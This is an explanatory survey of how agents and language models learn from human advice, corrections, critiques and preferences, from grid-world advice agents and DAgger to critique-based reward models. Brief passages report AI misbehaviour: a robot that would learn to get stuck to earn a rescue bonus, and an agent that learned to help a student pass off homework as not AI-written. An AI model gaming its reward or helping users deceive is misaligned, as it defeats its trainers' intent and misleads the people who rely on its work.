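Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, built an agent that needs no conditions at all. It understands "up", "down", "left" and "right", and it obeys immediately. The name comes from a comparison with physics: an instruction pushes the agent in some direction, and "friction" eventually brings it to a stop. The friction setting, S, is the number of steps for which the agent follows a single instruction. At each step it chooses an action as follows:

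1. If the person has just given an instruction, the agent stores it for the current situation, replacing any earlier one, and obeys it.
2. If it is still within the S steps of the last instruction, it repeats that instruction. It also stores the instruction for each situation it passes through that doesn't have one yet.
3. If no recent instruction is in force but it has one stored for this situation, it obeys that one.
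4. Otherwise it chooses by reinforcement learning.

Krening and Feigh tested the agent in Radiation World, a small grid where it must find an injured person and take him to the exit without entering a radioactive area. With S set to 5, a simulated teacher needed only two instructions, "down" and then "right". The agent completed the rescue in 10 steps and earned a reward of 102 on every attempt, including the first. This route runs beside the radiation, but with four instructions the teacher could send the agent on a safer one, which took 12 steps and earned 100. The agent keeps to the safer route even though the shorter one earns more, because a stored instruction always overrides what it has learned from reward. Krening and Feigh wanted this so that people could decide how the agent does a task as well as whether it succeeds.

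They then compared the agent with Policy Shaping, which treats good and bad marks as uncertain evidence about the right action. Both agents learned from the same simulated teacher, which had a recommended move for every square. The teacher told the first agent the recommended move, but marked the Policy Shaping agent's own move as good if it matched the recommendation and bad if it didn't. The agent that received advice 20% of the time learned faster than the Policy Shaping agent that received critique 98% of the time. Some of this gap is expected, because an instruction identifies the right move out of four, while a bad mark still leaves three possibilities.

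In the trial with real people, 24 participants aged 18 to 62 trained both agents by voice. Half started with the advice agent and half with the critique agent. They gave the advice agent its four words. They could critique the other agent in any words ("That's great", "That is a bad idea"), and software classified each remark as positive or negative. Participants could stop whenever the agent was doing what they wanted or they were tired of training it.

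The advice agent earned a higher average reward than the critique agent (p < 0.001), took fewer steps per attempt (p = 0.004) and needed less training time (p < 0.001). People found it less frustrating (p = 0.005). They also rated it as more intelligent, quicker to respond, clearer in how it used their input and better at doing the task as they intended. The number of remarks people gave did not differ significantly between the two agents (p = 0.26). Krening and Feigh call the numbers statistically equal, although a test on 24 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

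A person giving critique can respond to an action only after the agent has taken it. One participant quoted in *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) felt "powerless to direct future actions" when giving critique, especially when the agent was about to jump into the radioactive pit.

The trial doesn't show how much of the difference came from the type of feedback, because the two algorithms also use feedback differently. The advice agent obeys an order at once, keeps following it for several steps and never forgets it. Policy Shaping weighs each critique against the agent's own experience, so a person may say "bad" and see the agent repeat the action. The critique also passed through software that could misread it, while the advice agent only had to recognise four words.

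Feigh and Krening describe a second experiment that suggests the way an agent obeys matters a great deal. Another 24 people trained four agents that learned from spoken directions with the same underlying algorithm. One agent followed each instruction for five steps and another for a single step. The third obeyed only with a certain probability, somewhat like Policy Shaping, and the fourth waited two seconds before obeying. People found the five-step agent the least frustrating and the delayed agent the most. The five-step agent also earned more reward than the delayed and probabilistic agents, in less time and with less input. All four received advice, so the differences came from how they followed it. Some of the advantage over Policy Shaping in the first trial may have had the same cause.

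Carrying an instruction forward doesn't always help. In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in a maze that people could only partly see. Twenty-four people used a version without hazards, and 30 used a version with water to avoid. This time people gave the lowest ratings to the agent that obeyed only 60% of the time. The one-step agent earned the most reward, and in the maze without hazards, the five-step agent needed more advice than at least one other agent. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that people may have kept interrupting its five steps to change its direction.

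### When the advice is wrong

An instruction that was correct when the person gave it can become wrong when the agent extends it to later steps. Krening and Feigh saw this in a simulation where the teacher spoke at random on 20% of the steps. An agent with S = 5 started out better than one with S = 1 but ended up worse. When the teacher told the agent to go right in an open corridor, the agent kept following the instruction until it reached a wall, and it stored "right" for the square beside the wall as well. It then spent many later attempts walking into the wall, because the teacher rarely spoke there.

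Krening and Feigh attribute this to the simulated teacher, since a person who saw the agent hit a wall would quickly give it another instruction. That is probably true of walls, but other cases where the agent wrongly extends an instruction are harder to see. Suppose a traveller takes an overnight flight on the 12th, and the booking agent carries "choose the 12th" over to the hotel page, where the right date is the 13th. The page accepts the date, so the person has no obvious reason to step in.

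Krening and Feigh's agent relies entirely on the teacher to fix such errors by giving a new instruction for the same situation. According to Krening and Feigh, advice has a permanent influence in most other systems, but a few can use reward to recover from bad advice. The Mario agent drops advice after a set number of tries and keeps only what has worked. It recovered even from advice that one of the researchers designed to be as harmful as possible, such as standing still while an enemy approaches. In earlier work that Krening and Feigh mention, a soccer-playing agent learned values that cancelled out bad advice, and another system penalized its agent for ignoring advice, with a penalty that shrank as the agent gained experience.

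Recovery through reward has a drawback. An agent that judges advice by reward would eventually abandon the safer route in Radiation World because that route earns 100 instead of 102, even though the person chose it on purpose. The reward also has to reflect the mistake. If the booking agent earns a point for any completed purchase, it will never learn from experience that it booked the wrong night.

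### Learning to understand advice first

The agents described so far need a programmer to define what each piece of advice means. In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2021), the agent learns what advice means for itself. It trains in two phases and then works alone.

In the *grounding* phase, the agent practises simple tasks while a coach gives advice, and it earns reward for following the advice correctly. The policy takes the advice as an input, along with the situation and the task. Following "go west" is much easier than finding the way through a maze, so the agent quickly learns to follow advice. In the *improvement* phase, a coach uses advice to guide the agent through a new, harder task. The system records the successful runs, removes the advice from the record, and trains a second policy to take the same actions without it.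 This step is the "distillation" in the title, and it produces the policy that people eventually use.

For the booking agent, grounding would mean practising instructions such as "filter by date" on simple forms. A coach could then use these instructions to guide it through complicated trips, and the second policy would learn to filter by date without being told.

Agents have difficulty learning to follow abstract advice from reward alone. For example, a simulated four-legged robot made little progress in learning to follow waypoints, or positions along a route. Watkins and colleagues solved this by using one kind of advice to teach another. A coach guides an agent that already understands simple directions, and the system records the agent's actions alongside the waypoints a coach would have given. A new policy then learns to produce the same actions from the waypoints.

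To compare methods, the researchers counted each instruction, reward or demonstration step as one unit of supervision. In simulated mazes, the best form of advice, including its grounding phase, needed one eighth as much supervision as demonstrations and less than one twentieth as much as reinforcement learning. A single waypoint covers many steps that a demonstration would have to specify individually. On the largest maze, agents trained with this advice succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 28% for demonstrations and 8% for reinforcement learning at the same stage.

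These figures assume that every unit takes the same effort, which Watkins and colleagues admit is a strong simplification. Grounding also takes effort up front. In the simple mazes, that effort became worthwhile once the agent had four new mazes to learn, but it would take more than four with the four-legged robot. A reinforcement learner that trained for long enough also did better than the advised robot, whose performance levelled off.

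A trial with human coaches had only two or three runs per condition, and all the coaches were researchers at the same university. In a grid world where the agent opened doors and moved objects, 30 minutes of coaching gave slightly worse results on average than 30 minutes of demonstrations. With a four-legged robot, which people couldn't control well enough to demonstrate anything, coaching worked about as well as a scripted reward that used far more supervision.

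Grounding can also go wrong without anyone noticing. If a coach says "open the door" only when a door is in front of the agent, the agent may learn to open any door it sees and ignore the words.

The coach can also give advice after the run. The new policy attempts the task alone, and the coach adds advice to the recording. The advice-following policy then works out what action the advice would have led to at each step, and the new policy learns from those actions. This did at least as well as live coaching in the mazes but worse in the grid world. It is a variant of an older method, DAgger, which explains why feedback on an agent's own runs can be more useful than additional demonstrations.

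### Why it helps to correct the agent's own runs

Suppose the booking agent learns only from demonstrations. The person demonstrating always picks the date the traveller asked for, so no demonstration shows a page with the wrong flight selected. If the agent selects the wrong flight, it has no example of what to do next and may well make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how much damage this can do. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let e be the rate at which the agent's choice differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the *expert* encounters. Then for plain imitation

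agent's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + e × T²

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 0.01 × 100² = 100. A run of 100 steps can't cost more than 100 anyway, so the formula guarantees nothing, even though the agent matches the expert 99% of the time.

That worst case can occur. An agent that is always wrong at step 1 but would be right in the other 99 situations on the expert's path has an average error rate of 1%. But its first mistake takes it off the path, and if it never finds its way back, it can go wrong at all 100 steps. If the errors are spread evenly instead, the agent has a 63% chance of leaving the path at some point. Assuming again that it never recovers, it goes wrong at 37 steps on average.

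DAgger, short for "Dataset Aggregation", collects the missing examples:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the agent trains on the demonstrations.
2. The agent attempts the task, and the system records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert says what she would have done in each of those situations.
4. The system adds her answers to all the earlier data and retrains the agent on everything. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

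If the agent selects the Saturday flight in step 2, the expert will see that page in step 3 and can answer "go back and change the date". At the end, the system keeps whichever of the trained policies performs best. For that policy, Ross and colleagues prove that

agent's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + u × e × T + a constant

Here u is the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. The constant doesn't grow with T. If u is 1, the main term is 1 × 0.01 × 100 = 1, compared with 100 for plain imitation.

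The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the expert can recover from the agent's mistakes. Before payment, a wrong date takes one click to fix, so u is small. After the agent has paid for a nonrefundable ticket, even an expert may not be able to save the trip. In the worst case u is as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain imitation's.

The error rate e also has a different meaning in the second formula, where it is the rate that the best available policy could achieve on the situations that the successive agents reached. These situations are more varied than the expert's, so 1% is harder to achieve, and using 0.01 for both methods makes DAgger look somewhat better than it should. The proof also requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to u × T, unlimited runs in each round, and a strongly convex loss function, which neural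 networks generally lack. DAgger can still work without a guarantee. Ross and colleagues used it to train agents to steer a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and to play Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. It outperformed earlier methods in both games.

### Corrections to robots

DAgger's expert has to name the right action for every situation, which is difficult when the actions are motor speeds that change many times a second. In *Learning Robot Motion Control with Demonstration and Advice-Operators*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2008) let the teacher select a stretch of the robot's motion and choose an operation to apply to it. An operator for "turn more tightly", for example, could raise the turning speed by 10% at every recorded point in the stretch. The teacher never has to supply a number, and the corrected points become new training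 data. Argall (2009) notes in *Learning Mobile Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Corrective Feedback* that the robot also doesn't have to return to the situation where it made the mistake, which is often impossible for a moving machine.

On a Segway robot that had to drive to a given position, the corrections improved success and accuracy, and worked at least as well as additional demonstrations. In a simpler method, from *Learning robot motion control from demonstration and human advice* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2009), the teacher only flags the bad stretches. The learner still ended up more successful and efficient than its teacher. Argall, Browning and Veloso (2012) later found, in *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control*, that feedback improved the robot more than extra demonstrations did and required less data. The two kinds of data also covered different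 situations and actions, as one would expect from the argument for DAgger.

Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, apply a similar idea to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A person watches a failed attempt and writes one sentence, such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model extracts the direction, approximate size and time window of the correction. The system then adds a small push to the robot's own movements during that window and otherwise leaves them unchanged.

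After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, it kept missing objects it could previously pick up. Each correction took 40 to 80 seconds to write and was used for ten attempts. With corrections, success on familiar objects rose from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions, and success on a new object rose from 2 out of 30 to 24 out of 30. The arm never managed to fold a shirt or stack boxes, with or without a correction.

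Kwon and colleagues had expected this because they had sorted the failures of two such models on 90 simulated tasks. In about half of the failing instructions, the robot misunderstood what to do, for example by taking the wrong one of several identical bowls. In about a quarter, it picked the wrong object because it failed to recognise the right one, and in 5–7% it gave up after the first part of the task. In the remaining 22–23%, it had the right object and plan but misjudged how far or how hard to move, which is the only kind of failure a push can fix. In simulation, corrections fixed 65 of 139 failed attempts on familiar tasks but only 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones.

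A correction can also make a successful attempt fail. When the researchers applied one correction to all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, it rescued 5 of the 9 failures but ruined 8 of the 41 successes. The other simulation results don't count this harm because the system corrected only attempts that had already failed. The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, so the results don't show how well an untrained user would do. The robot doesn't learn from the correction. The system replays the same push, and a new task or robot position needs a new correction.

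Many researchers change the policy itself by letting a person take control when the robot gets into trouble and training the robot on what the person does. DAgger would treat those actions as expert answers, which assumes that they are good. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. People tended to step in after the robot had stopped making progress, and their corrections were worse than their own demonstrations. The robot also eventually learned actions that were often better than the person's in the same situation. Sometimes the two were following different strategies, such as gripping an object from the left or the right.

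Q-OIL therefore treats a correction mainly as a hint about what to try. It adds a bonus, b, to the reward for each action the person takes while in control. A simple bonus would backfire, because reinforcement learning passes value back to whatever came before, and the robot would learn to get stuck so that someone would rescue it. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two estimates of future reward. The first, Q_task, ignores the bonus. The second, which guides the policy, learns towards

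reward + b + γ × Q_task(next situation, next action)

where γ is the discount factor and b is 0 unless the person was in control. The bonus makes the corrected action itself more attractive, but the actions that led up to it gain nothing. As the robot improves and people step in less often, the bonus fades and the task's own reward takes over. Teegavarapu and colleagues report 10–50% higher success than competing methods, in simulation and on real robots.

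*BEE* (2026) describes a way to follow some parts of a correction more closely than others. A person who guides a gripper towards a socket may always lower it to the same height but approach from a different side each time. BEE trains a model to predict how people would correct a proposed movement and how much their corrections vary along each dimension. The policy has to stay close to the corrections along the dimensions where they agree, and reinforcement learning can improve on them along the others. On three real-world tasks, BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement learning methods, and it needed the fewest interventions. However, if people all make the same clumsy movement, BEE will keep the robot close to it, whereas Q-OIL's fading bonus would let the robot move away.

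## How do language models learn from written critiques?

A language model can often write a better answer, without any training, when a written critique is added to its prompt. But the model itself doesn't change, so the next person who makes the same request is likely to get the original mistake. The goal of training on critiques is a model that gets the answer right the first time, without a critique in the prompt.

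Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, give a small example. The task is to write a Python function that returns the sum of every other element of a list, starting with the first. The model's answer is

`return sum(lst)`

which adds up the whole list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 10 instead of 4. A person writes that the code sums every element instead of every other one, and that it should slice the list in steps of 2 before summing. After reading this, a model changes the line to

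`return sum(lst[::2])`

where `[::2]` selects every second element. There are now four pieces of text: the task, the wrong answer, the critique and the revised answer. Training methods differ in which of these the model sees and which it learns to write.

### Training on the revised answer

The simplest method treats the revised answer as a demonstration. Some of the same researchers tried this on text summaries in 2022, and *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023) extended it to programs. Chen and colleagues call it imitation learning from language feedback, or ILF. One round for code works like this:

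1. The model writes programs for a set of tasks, and the system keeps the ones that fail the task's tests.
2. A person writes a critique of a failed program.
3. A second model, the refiner, reads the task, the failed program and the critique, and writes several revisions.
4. The system runs the tests again and keeps revisions that pass.
5. The original model trains on pairs of a task and a revised program.

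In step 5 the model sees neither the wrong program nor the critique. Training minimises

−log π(revised program | task)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y in response to x. In the example, `sum(lst[::2])` becomes a more likely answer to the original request. The critique affects the model only through the revision it made possible.

Chen and colleagues tested ILF on MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems for beginners, with a 6.1-billion-parameter model called CodeGen-Mono. The model failed 321 of the problems in all 30 attempts. Paid annotators then wrote critiques and corrected programs, and 195 of these passed the quality checks. Each annotation took 27 minutes on average and cost $23. The researchers trained the refiner on 44 of the corrected programs. On 128 other problems that the original model had always failed, 19% of the refiner's revisions passed. For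 61% of those problems, at least one of 30 revisions passed, which gave 78 training examples.

The researchers then compared models on 100 test problems:

| What the model trained on | Passes on one attempt | Passes at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Programs that people corrected | 33% | 68% |
| Revisions based on human critiques (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
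| Revisions based on a model's critiques | 19–25% | 55–59% |

With so few problems, the gap between 36% and 33% could easily be chance. It is more surprising that MBPP's own solutions helped so little, since they are all correct. Chen and colleagues suspect that these programs differ too much from what the model would write. A revision stays close to the model's own program and fixes a mistake the model actually makes. The same argument supports correcting an agent's own runs instead of adding demonstrations.

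The last row comes from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that wrote both the critiques and the revisions, so either could explain the poor result. Its critiques were less accurate than people's and covered fewer bugs. Using it on up to 200 problems didn't close the gap, but Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow as models improved. Much of the later work uses a model as the critic.

A passing revision doesn't prove that the critique helped, since the refiner might have fixed the program anyway. To check this, the researchers gave CodeGen-Mono critiques that belonged to other programs. It repaired 4.0% of the programs at least once in ten attempts, compared with 13.8% when it had the right critiques. The trained refiner succeeded less often when the critique mentioned more bugs.

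Summaries can't be checked by running tests, so a language model judged which revision best followed the critique, and the original model trained on that revision. Its summaries kept improving with more human critiques, up to the 5,000 collected, and were at least as good as those it produced after training on summaries written by people.

### Rewarding the second attempt

ILF does not learn from failed revisions. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use reinforcement learning, which can also learn from failures. The model writes a first attempt y₀ at a task x, a critic comments on it, and the model writes a second attempt y₁. Each attempt receives a reward R between 0 and 1.

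Training a model to maximize the total reward for both attempts can make it better at revising without improving its first attempts, which doesn't help a user who wants a working function straight away. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying, a model trained this way solved 35% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 37% for a model trained without critiques. Song and colleagues found much the same on most of their tests, but on a puzzle called Binary Matrix, the first-attempt score rose from 13% to 95%.

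Their main method, *self-distillation*, trains the model to give its second answer to the original prompt. For each second attempt, it changes the model in the direction

A × ∇ log π(y₁ | x), with A = R(y₁) − average R(y₀)

This is COACH's update rule with A in place of the person's mark, and it treats the second answer as if the model had given it in response to the task alone. Suppose the model tries the coding task eight times and two of these first attempts pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. A revision that passes then has A = 0.75 and becomes more likely as a first answer, while one that fails has A = −0.25 and becomes less likely.

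Song and colleagues explain why two other standard choices fail. One compares each second attempt with the average *second* attempt. With a good critic, nearly every revision passes, so a passing revision scores little or no better than average. If each revision has a 95% chance of passing, all the revisions in a group of eight pass 66% of the time. The update is then zero, even if every first attempt was wrong.

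The other problem arises because the model wrote y₁ after reading a critique, but training is supposed to improve what it writes without one. The exact statistical correction multiplies each update by

π(y₁ | x) / π(y₁ | x, y₀, critique)

This is the product of one ratio for every *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step, so small differences compound. If the ratio is 0.97 for each of 200 tokens, the product is 0.002, and if it is 1.03, the product is about 370. A few answers can therefore dominate training. Capping the ratios didn't solve this, so Song and colleagues dropped the correction and accepted some bias to keep training stable.

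ILF fits the same formula if A is 1 for a revision that passes and 0 for one that fails. In their tests, this version did worse than the full method.

A second method, *feedback modelling*, keeps the reward for both attempts and trains the model to predict the critique. Given the task and `return sum(lst)`, the model learns to write that the code adds up every element. This helps most when the model nearly always fails. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a model that relies on reward needs roughly 1,000 attempts to get any useful signal, but every failed attempt can receive a critique. The trained model can also critique and revise its own answers when no critic is available, although the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

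Both methods improved first attempts:

| Test | Before training | Reward only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzle) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| WritingBench (score out of 10) | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

The gains were largest when the test problems closely resembled the training problems. Self-distillation did worse when the researchers replaced each critique with only a verdict, correct or incorrect, so the content of the critiques mattered.

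A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, not a person, wrote all of these critiques, and the learner was a Llama model with 8 billion. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information about the problems that the larger model supplied. The test with bare verdicts can't rule this out, because a verdict contains almost none of that information.

### Finding the wrong token

Another kind of self-distillation needs no revised answer. It goes through the original answer and computes how much the critique changes the probability of each token:

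advantage = log π(token | task, critique, answer so far) − log π(token | task, answer so far)

Suppose the model has written `return sum(lst` and gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.8. With the critique in the prompt, that probability drops to 0.1, because a slice is now more likely. The bracket's advantage is log(0.1 / 0.8) = −2.08, so training makes it less likely at that point. The word `return` is about equally likely with or without the critique, so its advantage is close to zero. One written comment thus gives every token its own advantage, without a person having to locate the error.

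Training on a critique corrects the right parts of an answer only if the critique follows the answer closely, as Kara and Ersoy (2026) found in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, using critiques from a larger model that could see a reference solution. The larger model copied the small model's correct steps word for word and rewrote the wrong ones. After training, 35.8% of the small model's answers were correct, compared with 30.6% when the reference solution replaced the critique and 19.7% with only a right-or-wrong reward.

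The reference solution made nearly every token less likely, even in answers that were already correct, because it used different steps and wording. A critic that wrote "This step is correct" without repeating the step had the same effect. The exact margins are uncertain because Kara and Ersoy tested on only 30 problems and used the same problems to choose the best version of each model.

### Corrections in ordinary conversations

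The same calculation works with whatever a user types next. Someone who runs the function and replies "that adds up all of them, I wanted every second one" has written a critique while trying to get the job done. *PersonaForge* (2026) counted phrases that signal an error in people's conversations with agents, and found them in 38.7% of sessions with more than one user message. Of these corrections, 36% came after the agent used a tool, for example to run a command.

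Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained on 14,000 real conversations. They put each user's reply into the prompt as a "future user message" and computed the advantage of every token in the preceding answer. In one example, a user asks for YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and complains. Training then makes the words after "YES" less likely.

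Most models improved slightly on most tests. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts rose from 14.0 to 15.5. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval (37.9 to 46.1) but got worse on the hard prompts (9.0 to 7.8). The users had been talking to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the Qwen models were learning from complaints about other models' answers. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers instead, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9.

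These conversations came from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, which kept about 3% of the original set. Most replies aren't corrections. A follow-up may just move the task forward, and users may change their minds about what they want (*UPSHIFT*, 2026). Kleine Buening and colleagues found that an unrelated reply such as "What is 27*4?" produces advantages near zero, so it barely changes the model. When trained on a random sample of unfiltered conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval (50.7), but its score on the hard prompts fell to 13.4.

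*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent while people use it. A second model reads each user reply or tool result and rates the agent's last action as good, bad or neither. If the reply contains a real correction, the model also condenses the correction into a short hint. The system uses the ratings as reward and the hints for self-distillation. Almost every action gets a rating. Hints are rarer, but they show what to change.

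In the main experiment, language models played three users who each wanted responses in a particular style. When all three shared one agent, the method combining votes and hints took an average of 10.3 sessions to satisfy them without being told what they wanted. Votes alone took 14.1 sessions, hints alone took 29.7, and two systems that store notes about each user took about 15. With a separate agent for each user, the combined method took 15.0 sessions and was no longer faster than the note-taking systems. The styles were simple to check (one user wanted at least 100 tokens of comments on homework), so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent can learn from corrections of factual or coding errors.

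One of the simulated users was a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, and the agent learned to provide them. This illustrates Kleine Buening and colleagues' warning that a method that learns from users' replies can't distinguish a legitimate correction from an attempt to steer the model towards evasive or harmful behaviour. Their experiments on adapting to individuals also used simulated users. After only 50 replies from one such user, the adapted model won 85% of comparisons with the original, and an ill-intentioned user might be able to change a model just as quickly.

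Users' replies can also train a reward model. *WildReward* (2026) reports that reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on real conversations without preference labels, matched or beat conventional ones, including some with 70 billion. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), two training methods complemented each other. Reinforcement learning on users' behaviour mainly improved the agent's recommendations, and self-distillation on what users said mainly improved its handling of their objections.

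### Turning comments into marks on single states

A reward model can learn from a comment more precisely if the system first works out which states (situations) the comment is about. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, used a language model to do this. The language model receives the person's comment, the agent's trajectory and the positions of landmarks, and returns a list of states marked 1 for good or 0 for bad. The reward model then trains on these marks.

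For the coding task, the critique might become a 0 for `return sum(lst)` and a 1 for `return sum(lst[::2])`, a line the model hasn't written yet. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues have tried this with agents that moved through a grid, controlled a simulated robot arm and turned a Rubik's cube, but not with language models.

Twenty-six people wrote comments to guide an agent through a grid, along a path that only they could see. At first, many comments were useless to the model that translated them into marks. One person told the agent to follow the grey path to the star, but the model had no information about where either was. The researchers then gave people two paragraphs of instructions, which included referring to landmarks and saying which steps were good or bad. With these instructions, 70.6% of the marks were correct. After four comments, the agent followed the whole path exactly in 25.5%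 of runs, compared with none without instructions.

An agent that received the true mark for every square it visited did about as well as the agent with human comments, at 25.0%, but after a single round of feedback the agent with human comments was ahead. A comment such as "Go above the clock" can point to a square the agent has never reached, while the true marks covered only squares it had visited.

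### Reward models that write critiques

Some reward models are themselves language models that write a critique of two answers before choosing the better one. They are similar to the AI critics that help human reviewers, but the training algorithm mostly uses only their choice. Researchers usually train them on preference labels, with a reward of 1 for choosing the answer that people preferred and 0 otherwise.

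A reward model that guesses between two answers is right half the time. Suppose the answers are `return sum(lst)` and `return sum(lst[::2])`, and the second is correct. A model that prefers the second because it is "more comprehensive" still gets the full reward, so training reinforces the bad reasoning along with the right choice.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models choose correctly between two answers but write a flawed critique. The paper puts this at 20–30% of correct choices, although some of the rates it reports are higher. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised model with 7 billion parameters. A critique counted as flawed if it had too little in common with one a person had written about the same answers. A critique that identified a real fault the person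 hadn't mentioned would therefore count as flawed.

Human critiques were useful as a reference for judging other critiques. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini agreed with the labels 49% of the time when it judged the critiques directly, and 86% of the time when it compared their main points with those of a human critique.

The researchers built this comparison into the reward:

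- 0 if the model chooses the wrong answer
- 1 if it chooses the right answer but its critique misses the person's main points
- 1 + λ if it chooses the right answer and its critique matches them, where λ is a number between 0 and 1

A good critique earns nothing if the choice is wrong. When the researchers removed that condition, accuracy fell.

Most preference data has no human critiques, and giving the extra reward only on examples that have them worked worse than not giving it at all, probably because this applied different standards to the two parts of the data. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward a critique would receive if a human critique were available. MetaRM has to keep learning during training, because the reward model's critiques change and MetaRM's predictions would otherwise become less accurate.

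A 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 63.4% across seven benchmarks with the extra reward and 61.6% without it. (The paper lists the first average as 64.8%, but that doesn't match its seven individual scores.) The effect was larger when the researchers used each reward model to train another language model. On average, four AI judges preferred the model trained with the critique-based reward in 52% of comparisons and the other model in 39%.

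MetaRM reduces a human critique to a single number, which loses information about what the critique got wrong. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of that information by using a language model to turn each human critique into a checklist of points that a good critique of that pair of answers should make. The dataset had 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a preference label. A second model learned to write checklists for pairs without a human critique, and a third learned to check a critique against a checklist. For the coding pair, the checklist might include "the first answer adds every element" and "the second starts with the first element, as the task requires".

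The checker labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e as the number of points in each group, the critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets one point right, omits one and gets one wrong scores 2 / (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4. A false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. The reward for a correct choice is 1 + λq, and a wrong choice still earns 0.

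The checklist also helps when the model chooses the wrong answer from a pair on every attempt. All its rewards are 0, so it has nothing to learn from. The system then shows the model the checklist and the points it missed, without revealing which answer people preferred, and lets it try again. If the new attempt is correct, it replaces one of the failed ones, and the model learns to produce it without seeing the checklist, much as a coding model can learn to write the revised line from the original request.

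Li and colleagues trained two models in this way and compared them with versions trained in other ways on the same data:

| Training method | Qwen3-4B, average of seven benchmarks | Gemma3-12B, average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Human critiques as a single number (Wang, Wang and colleagues' method) | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

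In this comparison, reducing critiques to a number made almost no difference to accuracy. EnGRICH's advantage also depended on extending the checklists to pairs that had only preference labels. When Li and colleagues used checklists only for the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, Gemma's average dropped to 67.4%, no better than with preference labels alone. Results improved steadily as they raised the number of human critiques from zero to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000.

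## What does a critique tell the learner that a preference label does not?

Suppose the booking agent attempts the Vienna trip twice. It books the Friday flight in run A and the Saturday flight in run B, and a person says that A is better. The person gives no numerical scores, so a reward model has to infer them from many such choices. The standard tool for this is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to the behaviour of game-playing agents and simulated robots.

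The reward model predicts a reward for every step. If R_A and R_B are the totals for the two runs, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

With R_A = 2 and R_B = 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same answer. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

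Training reduces −log P for the choice the person made. In the example this loss is 0.31, and it shrinks as the gap between A and B widens. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. This keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so the loss from one mistaken label can't exceed 3.0.

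### Which difference mattered?

The formula compares totals, so a label doesn't show which step made one run better. Suppose A and B also differ in the seat and the hotel. Training on the label raises the predicted reward of every step in A by the same amount, and lowers the predicted reward of every step in B by that amount. Steps that both runs share cancel out, but the Friday flight, the aisle seat and the hotel near the station all get equal credit. Working out which of many actions made the difference is called *credit assignment*.

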